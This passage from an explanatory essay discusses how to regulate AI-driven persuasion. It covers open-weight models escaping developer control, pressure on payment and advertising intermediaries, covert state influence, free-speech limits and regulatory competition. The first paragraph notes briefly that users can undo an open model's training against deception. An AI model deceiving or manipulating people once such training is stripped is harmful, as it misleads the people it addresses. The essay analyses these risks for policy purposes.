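Sandberg also compares attempts to ban technologies and finds that bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many parties are involved. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, meet all three conditions. Once thousands of people have copied a model, its developer can't withdraw it or stop someone from using it by closing their account, and users can undo its training against deception.

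Open models defeat rules that rely on the developer, but not rules about what a shop or campaign may do. A mattress shop that uses an open model still has an address, a bank account and customers who can sue. Sandberg gives the example of online gambling in the United States, where a 2006 law stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Some people got around it, but the law kept the American market from growing. Authorities could put similar pressure on the payment companies, phone networks and advertising platforms that the operator of a persuasive bot needs to reach people and make money. Fraudsters would still get through, as they do with automated calls.

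States that use influence covertly are harder to restrain. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and a fine would do little to deter a group like Storm-1516. States could promise one another to hold back, but they would have difficulty checking that others had kept the promise, as with biological weapons. Exposing an operation makes its accounts less useful but does little harm to the government behind it. It is probably more practical to help the people being targeted, for example with chatbots that warn users when reliable information about a news story is scarce.

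Free speech limits both what democracies can do about AI influence and what they should do. A government with the power to forbid manipulative political messages could use it against opponents whose messages are merely persuasive. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it probably violated the First Amendment. The law is less settled for chatbots. In May 2025, another federal judge, in the 2024 lawsuit against Character.AI, declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

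The distinction between persuasion and manipulation helps here, because a government can forbid a false medical endorsement without forbidding an argument. The EU's code draws this distinction less clearly, since its definition of harmful manipulation includes distorting beliefs "through persuasion". That breadth is sensible in a company's risk assessment, because a very persuasive model can be dangerous even when it gives real reasons, but it would be alarming in a law that punished speakers. Rules on fake identities, hidden sponsorship and the treatment of children raise fewer problems of this kind than rules on which political arguments an AI may make.

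Regulators also compete with one another. McNeil describes a European strategy that combines digital regulation with economic ambition, while political leaders around the world weigh control of AI against market leadership. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also called for a federal law that would override many of them, with an exception for child safety. That exception may help explain why states have kept passing laws about children and companion bots.

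A regulator with a large market is partly protected from this pressure, because a company that leaves loses its customers there. The EU has still yielded in part. It postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But enforcement of the manipulation ban and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2026.
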